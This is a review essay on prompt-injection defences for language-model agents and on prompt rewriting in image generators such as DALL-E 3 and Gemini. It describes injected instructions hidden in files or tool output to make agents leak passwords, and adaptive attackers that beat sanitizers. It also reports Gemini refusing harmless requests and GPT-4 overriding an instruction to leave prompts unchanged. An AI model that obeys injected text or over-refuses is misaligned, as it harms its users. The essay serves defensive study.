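Nearly all of the layered defence's advantage on Qwen came from checking the answer. With the two prompt changes alone, static attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time, only slightly less often than with spotlighting. The check reduced that to 9.7% and caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals. It runs in a context that doesn't contain the attacker's message, so it provides some of the benefit of a rewriting scaffold without a rewriter. But the model checks its own answer, and Qwen was evidently worse at this than Llama.

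*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports checking the output. Its automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check in ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, code can easily detect a known secret but would have more trouble detecting a mistaken payment.

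### Rewriting what an agent reads

*INFUSE* tests indirect attacks on agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software, and 56 harmful goals, such as leaking passwords or giving an outsider access. The attacker's text sits in files, settings or program output that the agent is likely to read while doing its job. Each test runs in an isolated container, and a language model judges whether the injected text influenced what the agent did. Without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models.

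The researchers compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten of the most vulnerable tasks, so the starting rate was much higher than in the full benchmark.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% |
| Markers around everything the agent reads | 25.7% |
| Rewriting as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

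Instructional hardening tells the agent to follow only the user's original task and repeats this after everything the agent reads. The two guard models are separate classifiers that block text they flag as malicious. For four of the five agents, the researchers ran hardening, markers and rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks, so the small gap between rewriting and the guard models is weak evidence that either works better.

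Rewriting made two of the models more vulnerable, raising attack success by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The neutral tone may have removed signs that would have made the agent suspicious. The rewriter also had no description of the user's task, so it could not tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones. Each agent's own model did the rewriting, so models prone to following injected text had to clean that text themselves.

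Here a plain instruction did much better than rewriting, unlike in the experiments with surrogate threats and redacted race and gender. In those experiments, the decider had to disregard something it knew about the case. An agent that reads a hostile file only has to keep doing what the user asked, and a reminder can help with that.

Hardening raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Markers lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini. *PARSE* points out a different problem with paraphrasing, which is that it rewords legitimate statements of authority along with the injected ones. For example, an agent reading a contract needs to know that "the tenant must give notice".

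He and colleagues got a much better result from rewriting. Their rewriter turns structured data into prose and commands into descriptions of what a text says. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. When GPT-4.1 mini acted only on the rewritten text, none of a set of static attacks succeeded. In a related version of the defence that only turned structured data into prose, 12.2% got through. Naming the source of a statement may help, since the agent can see that somebody else wants the report sent. But this test used one kind of attack and a more capable rewriter than some of those in *INFUSE*.

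When there was no attack, the agent that read only rewritten text completed fewer of its tasks (61.8%) than the agent with the researchers' full defence (70.6%). In the full defence, the agent reads the original text and proposes an action, such as sending an email. A second run reads the rewritten text, and the code carries out the action only if the second run proposes much the same one. The agent therefore keeps exact names and amounts, and rewriting errors matter only when they block a legitimate action.

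That arrangement would not work for Bob. His decider ignores the burning threat when it reads the original message, so it wouldn't propose a payment, and a check can only block payments.

### A sanitizer that knows the task

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, gave their rewriter information that the one in *INFUSE* lacked. Whenever the agent uses a tool, a sanitizer first receives the output and the user's task. It rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction, and the agent reads only this version. The researchers used the same prompt for every benchmark. These are the results with GPT-4o.

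| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, sanitizer | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

When AgentDojo's attacks were present, the agent completed 69.2% of its tasks with the sanitizer and 50.0% without it, so the sanitizer's benefits outweighed its drawbacks under attack. The researchers also examined nine tasks where it repeatedly reduced performance without an attack. They attributed two of these to missing information and seven to mistakes by the agent. That may understate the sanitizer's role, since an agent that makes a mistake mainly when it reads rewritten text may be reacting to the rewriting.

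In the abstract, the researchers describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which does not match the 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. They explain that some of the "attacks" there ask for harmless actions, which the sanitizer does not need to remove.

The researchers also doubt that the benchmarks measure security well. Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools into the agent's toolset, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also get full marks for usefulness by calling every available tool.

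Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the injected text. Some of the benchmark's checks are also too strict, and mark a correctly delivered message as a failure if the agent sent a second one. Correcting these problems raised an undefended agent's score under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. InjecAgent does not measure useful work at all, so a defence that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

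The most serious complaint about these tests is that the attacks are too easy. Many follow fixed patterns that a language model can recognise. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, the sanitizer stopped all of the standard attacks, but adding less obvious ones brought the total attack success rate to 12.5%. Adding an attacker that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds raised the rate to 30.0%.

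PromptArmor, a sanitizer that finds injected passages and cuts them out, failed against 75.5% of the same attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think their sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole output and so depends less on spotting the exact passage. In a separate study, He and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with an adaptive attacker and measured attack success rates of 29.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. Adaptive attack success rates for the same sanitizer vary widely with the attacker and the model, so developers should not compare them across studies.

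### Passing on only typed fields

A stricter scaffold does not let the decider read any outside text. A quarantined model, which cannot act, reads the untrusted material and fills in a form. Ordinary code checks that every entry is a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and passes only those entries to the decider.

In the previous section, the competitor threatened that it "might" burn money unless Bob paid by Friday or closed on Saturdays. Suppose Bob's scaffold converts this threat.

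| Field | Allowed values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amount demanded | A number | 300 |
| Deadline | A day of the week | Friday |
| Kind of threat | Burn own money, buy advertisements, other | Burn own money |
| Cost of carrying it out | A number | 100 |

Code can then change "burn own money" to "buy advertisements" with no risk of a refusal. A real advertising threat with the same numbers would produce the same form, so this also guarantees exactly equal treatment. But the form has no place for "might" or for the exception about Saturdays, so Bob's agent may pay when it did not have to.

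A paragraph can contain almost any instruction, while a form has a limited number of possible contents. That limit keeps out injected instructions, but it also keeps out useful details. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a shopping agent that receives each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. None of the 121 possible combinations can convey a command, or a detail such as a zip that broke after a week.

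They compared three agents with and without this protection, attacking each with a fixed injected text.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

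The zeros follow from the design, because the acting model never receives the injected text, so it matters little here that the attacker was not adaptive. The main finding is the effect on useful work. Scheduling a meeting mostly requires a list of free times, which fits into fixed choices. A bug report explains in prose what went wrong, but the form replaced that explanation with a type of bug from a list and the places in the code that looked suspicious.

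Jacob and colleagues added steps that recovered some of what was lost. A planning model reads the form and a clean copy of the code, then writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the bug report picks the best plan but returns only its number. An attacker who controls the judge can make it pick the worst of the three plans but can't add a new one. The extra models use more compute, and finding a form that worked took considerable testing.

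Typed fields can still contain false information. A fake review can get a score of 10, and a competitor can exaggerate what a threat would cost to carry out. Jacob and colleagues count this as deception rather than prompt injection, but Bob would still lose money. Their shopping agent uses the median score across all reviews, which limits the influence of any single one.

Some text has to reach its destination word for word. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a method in which the quarantined model stores this text under a label, and the acting model can tell a tool to send the labelled text without reading it. This protects the decision to send the message, but an attacker may still be able to change what the message says.

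### Models trained to keep instructions and data apart

The alternative to all of these scaffolds is to fine-tune the decider. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes StruQ, one of the better-known methods, in which code puts instructions and outside text in separate channels and the model is trained to obey only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, and Meta-SecAlign is a later version available for two sizes of Llama.

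He and colleagues tested both approaches on Llama 3.3 70B, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a sanitizer and fine-tuning.

| | No defence | PromptArmor | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks | 59.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% |
| Success of two kinds of static attack | 22.1% and 18.8% | 0.2% and 0.5% | 0.8% and 0.8% |
| Success of an adaptive attacker | Not tested | 41.0% | 24.6% |

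The two defences performed almost equally until the attacker could adapt. Fine-tuning then did better, allowing 15 successful attacks against the other defence's 25, but the adaptive test used only 61 cases, so the difference is suggestive rather than conclusive. The gain in completed tasks came mostly from the extra training correcting small format errors that the original model often made in its tool calls, and has little to do with security.

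Fine-tuning can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On the much smaller Llama 3 8B, StruQ and SecAlign stopped every attack in a static test, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 35.3% to 17.7% with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign. In *INFUSE*, Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

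Results also vary with the training method. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) compared defences on Llama 3 8B against ten kinds of static direct attack. PromptArmor resisted 55.4% of the attacks and Meta-SecAlign 57.0%. The paper's own method resisted 94.9%. It trains the model on varied examples in which the model first reasons about each instruction it finds.

Adaptive attackers are a problem for trained models too, especially if they can inspect the weights. Bayoumi and colleagues cite one such attack that had success rates of up to 85% to 95% against StruQ and SecAlign. The newest training methods therefore include a simulated attacker. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained two models to check whether each instruction they find is relevant to the user's task. The training used attacks that another model kept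 varying. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one model and 3.75% against the other. Those attackers could see only the models' outputs, like most outsiders who might attack Bob's agent.

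## Deployed products: image generators that rewrite the user's request

Most of the rewriters described so far existed only in experiments, but in October 2023 OpenAI released one to ChatGPT users along with the image generator DALL-E 3. When a user typed a request, the language model GPT-4 (the rewriter) turned it into a prompt, and DALL-E 3 (the decider) drew a picture from that prompt.

DALL-E 3 had to fill in whatever details a request left out. "A portrait of a veterinarian" does not mention the vet's age, gender or race, yet the picture has to show them. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the model by default drew a disproportionate number of people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI wanted the model to prefer a range of people when a request didn't specify these traits, and to prefer the people the user had described when it did.

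### What ChatGPT changed

GPT-4 added detail to vague requests to make the pictures more compelling. It also specified the gender and race of people the user had not described, removed the names of public figures, and described branded objects in generic terms. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "a stealth moderation system". Users could read the rewritten prompts by clicking on the pictures, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted, so the system was not completely hidden. The Decoder also reported that ChatGPT's standing instructions were to translate requests into English and replace some artists' names with adjectives describing their style.

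ChatGPT added race and gender to the text, whereas the blinding experiments removed them. A rewriter suits the task of making pictures more varied because it can set how often each group appears across many prompts. If GPT-4 specifies a woman in half of its veterinarian prompts, and DALL-E 3 follows them, half of the pictures will show women, whatever DALL-E 3 would have drawn by default.

Removing names was harder, because the rest of the description could still indicate who was meant. GPT-4 changed Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii to "a political leader" doing the same, and Nelson Mandela in a superhero's suit to "a well-respected elderly black politician" in one. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures from prompts that did not name them, so OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that checked the finished picture.

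OpenAI then tested the complete system on 500 requests from early users that seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without one. These figures do not show how often rewriting kept a public figure out of the picture, since some of the requests might not have produced one anyway.

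### How OpenAI scored the rewriting

OpenAI compared six ways of writing the prompts. ChatGPT had either its original instructions or a version OpenAI had tuned, and in four of the six a second model rewrote the prompt again.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

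Each score combines accuracy on several subtasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behaviour. The tests for demographic bias checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and how varied the additions were. OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of requests correctly. The scores also measure compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines, so a rewriter could score well while annoying users.

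Tuning the instructions added 3.2 points, and adding a second model added 10 to 13. Either second model with untuned instructions did better than tuned instructions alone. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, produced the best result.

OpenAI nevertheless launched the version that scored 64.0, citing latency, performance and user experience. It also said that tuning the instructions alone kept the system simpler. A second rewriter delays every picture, but the card does not give the delay, so outsiders can't judge whether avoiding it justified giving up 13 points. DALL-E 3's users evidently got a less compliant rewriter than OpenAI knew how to build, so its mistakes don't show how well rewriting could work at its best.

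### Potato people and other side effects

OpenAI uses "grounding" to mean specifying details that a request left open. It acknowledges that the rewriter sometimes grounded too much, especially in early versions, by adding people to scenes or giving human traits to nonhuman things. In one example, the rewriter applied a rule about people to a scene of tiny potato kings, which needed no people, and added a Filipino man with curly dark hair and a white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

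Some reasonable additions to a prompt had side effects because DALL-E 3 also changed parts of the image that the additions didn't describe. Adding only the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the park as well as the man. In another test, when the prompt described a guitarist as Asian and gave no race for the violinist next to him, DALL-E 3 drew both as Asian. Describing the guitarist as African did not affect the violinist in the same way.

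An image-prompt rewriter therefore can't limit its effect to one detail of the picture by changing only one word. Bob's rewriter has a similar problem if an advertising threat makes the whole message seem more businesslike, but his agent only answers yes or no, so less can change.

The card also warns that automatic rewriting may alter a request's meaning, have its own biases, and conflict with what an individual user wants. OpenAI did not measure how often any of this happened.

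### When the user has a particular picture in mind

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that measured the harm from the last problem. The analysis covers 1,893 people who each tried to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator in December 2023. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and those whose best copy was in the top 20% earned an extra $8.

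The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems.

| Arm | Image model | What happened to the participant's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | The older model | It went straight to the image model |
| DALL-E 3 (Verbatim) | The newer model | GPT-4 received it with a hidden instruction to leave it unchanged |
| DALL-E 3 (Revised) | The newer model | GPT-4 rewrote it as usual |

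Nobody told the participants that GPT-4 might change their words. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it and averaging their similarity to the target, as measured by another model, CLIP.

DALL-E 3 (Verbatim) scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 on this similarity scale, while DALL-E 3 (Revised) scored only 0.0069 higher. Rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). Even without rewriting, that advantage was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

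The main weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4 often ignored the hidden instruction and changed 59% of the prompts in the Verbatim arm. On a measure of word overlap where 100 means identical, prompts averaged 77 after rewriting in the Verbatim arm and 44 in the Revised arm. The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting. If the lighter rewriting also did some harm, a comparison with no rewriting would have shown a loss larger than 58%.

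Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details to the prompts it rewrote or subtly changed their meaning. A participant who asked for a woman with a red shopping basket was trying to match the woman in the target picture, so any detail GPT-4 invented was likely to be wrong. Added detail could help someone with only a vague idea of what they want, so 58% is not an estimate of the harm to a typical user. The researchers say the result does not mean that automatic rewriting is counterproductive in general.

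Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn. When the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 (Verbatim), the pictures improved by 0.0084, about half of the total gain. The other half came from people adapting to the newer model, for instance by writing prompts 24% longer. Participants in the Revised arm gained no more than the newer model alone had provided, as if they had not adapted.

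Participants may well have tried to adapt, but someone who changes "red" to "dark red" learns little from the next picture if GPT-4 has also moved the woman to a different shop. The difference between the two arms combines this difficulty in learning from the pictures with the direct damage to each prompt, so it does not show which mattered more.

A more capable rewriter would make fewer accidental changes, but it would still add details if instructed to. Kotte saw a similar effect with search queries, where rewriting did harm when the original wording was already right. Bob avoids this conflict because he is both the developer and the user, so his rewriter serves only his aims.

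### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had posted pictures of racially diverse Nazis and complained that Gemini would not draw white men. Accounts of the cause differ on whether a rewriter was involved.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. He does not mention rewritten prompts.

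*Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that Gemini rewrote requests to make the pictures more diverse, and attributed both the historical errors and the refusals to this rewriting. The article doesn't quote any of Gemini's rewritten prompts, but it reports that its author had seen ChatGPT edit his own requests in this way when DALL-E 3 came out.

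The two accounts may be compatible, because "tuning" is ambiguous. OpenAI used it for editing ChatGPT's written instructions, while many developers use it to mean fine-tuning. Google did not say which it meant.

If Platformer is right, the failure resembles a false detection. A request for German soldiers from the 1930s does not mention race, so a rule that adds variety to every such request will apply to it. Raghavan's examples of requests that Gemini should follow closely include "a white veterinarian with a dog", which a simple check for words about race would catch. Recognising the soldiers as a similar case requires some knowledge of history. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

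A fine-tuned model could make the same mistake if its training rewarded variety and included too few historical scenes. The Gemini case therefore doesn't give good reason to think rewriting is worse than fine-tuning, though it is good evidence that a developer has to specify when a preference should not apply. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for a later image generator had a section on "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias", which Willison suspected was inspired by the Gemini case.

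### Seeing the rewrite and switching it off

Image services have differed in how much they tell developers about rewriting and how much control over it they offer. The table draws on Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, Google's *Use prompt rewriter* and OpenAI's guide to its image generation tool.

| Service | Can the developer see the rewrite? | Can the developer switch it off? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
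| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure | Yes | No | Retired on March 4, 2026 |
| Imagen 3 and 4 on Google's Vertex AI | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Yes | Shutdown scheduled for August 17, 2026, at the earliest |
| OpenAI's current image tool, called through a chat model | Yes | The guide lists no switch | Available |

The two services may have different rules because they rewrite requests for different reasons. Google presented its rewriter as a way to get better pictures, so a developer who switched it off lost only picture quality. Microsoft's rewriter also added guidance to discourage pictures of public figures, copyrighted characters and violence, and an off switch would have let anyone remove that protection. This explanation is a guess, since it is based on only two services.

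Asking a rewriter to leave a prompt alone doesn't reliably prevent rewriting. In 2024, Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* gave developers a sentence to add to their prompts and said the sentence would ensure minimal rewriting. Jahani and colleagues used nearly the same sentence, from OpenAI's documentation, as their hidden instruction, and GPT-4 still changed most of the prompts. Microsoft's later page says developers can't disable the feature.

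Visible rewrites contain many details the user didn't request. Microsoft's example adds a setting sun and a snow-covered mountain to "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". Google's rewriter expanded an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes into about 130 words, and gave the raccoon different clothes when it rewrote the same request again. OpenAI's rewriter added less to a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter in a scarf, describing the animals as "cute and friendly".

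Seeing the rewrite helps users most before the picture is made. Google's web console could show the new prompt in a box where the user could edit or reject it. The other services return the rewrite to the developer's code along with the finished picture, so users of the developer's app see it only if the developer displays it. Because of its 30-word limit, Vertex AI also withheld the rewrite from people with long prompts, who had probably thought hardest about what they wanted.

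Google warned that turning off the rewriter could affect how well a picture matched the prompt. Jahani and colleagues found that DALL-E 3's pictures matched the target better with less rewriting. Google was writing about a different model and did not publish a measurement with its warning, so the two claims do not strictly contradict each other.

### Have newer models made rewriting unnecessary?

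DALL-E 3 needed a rewriter partly because it was a separate model that took only a text prompt. In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the same model that handled the conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) said the new generator could follow detailed instructions and draw on GPT-4o's full knowledge.

The rewriting step remained after this change. OpenAI's guide says that when a developer generates images through a chat model, that model still automatically revises the prompt to improve performance. Elon Musk's company xAI has a similar tool, in which the chat model decides when to generate an image and writes the prompt itself.

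Both companies also let developers bypass the chat model. xAI recommends its image endpoints to people who already have the exact prompt they want, and OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a direct route for making a single picture from one prompt. According to OpenAI's *Images*, the company's current image models do not return a revised prompt on that route. This could mean that nothing rewrites the prompt, or only that the developer can't see the rewritten version.

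Some of the rewriting may now happen in the model's reasoning. OpenAI (2026) introduced a thinking mode with ChatGPT Images 2.0 that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a carefully planned picture. Google is replacing Imagen with Gemini image models, according to its guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, and an earlier copy of the guide suggested a high thinking level for one of the replacements. A model that can see the original request while it plans the picture can check its additions against what the user wrote. Letting Bob see his original situation in the same way would defeat the purpose of rewriting it.

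Rewriting seems to have become less important as a safeguard, at least at OpenAI. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks that refuse bad requests before generation and a monitor that blocks bad inputs and finished pictures, but it does not list prompt rewriting among the protections. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models the card covers, produced a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the checks blocked 21.9% of attempts, and forbidden pictures got through in 1.09%.

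Part of this shift came from a change of policy. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it ended its general block on pictures of adult public figures and let them opt out instead, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported. After that, the company had much less reason to remove their names from prompts, regardless of how well the removal had worked.

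### The lack of a fine-tuned baseline

None of these products came with a published comparison of rewriting and retraining. OpenAI used its six scores to compare one rewriting arrangement with another, and Jahani and colleagues compared more rewriting with less. Neither tested a version of DALL-E 3 trained to draw varied people from the user's unrewritten request.

Comparing a product before and after an update does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because companies usually change several things at once. Between the early version of DALL-E 3 and its launch, the share of pictures with public figures in a test of 500 artificial prompts fell from 2.5% to zero. By then, OpenAI had expanded the blocklist, the refusals and the rewriting, and had added an output classifier. Any one of these changes could account for most of the drop.

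User complaints show that a rewriter can fail, but they are also a poor measure of how often it does. People shared Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis because the pictures were absurd, but few people would post an ordinary picture of a veterinarian to report that the rewriter worked.

A company could run the missing test with tools it already has. It would fine-tune a copy of an image model on varied pictures whose captions leave out race and gender, and put a rewriter in front of the unchanged original. It would then give both systems requests that mention people without describing them, requests that describe them, historical scenes, and scenes with no people. The first group would show which system produces the intended variety more reliably, and the other three would show how often each system adds variety where it doesn't belong.
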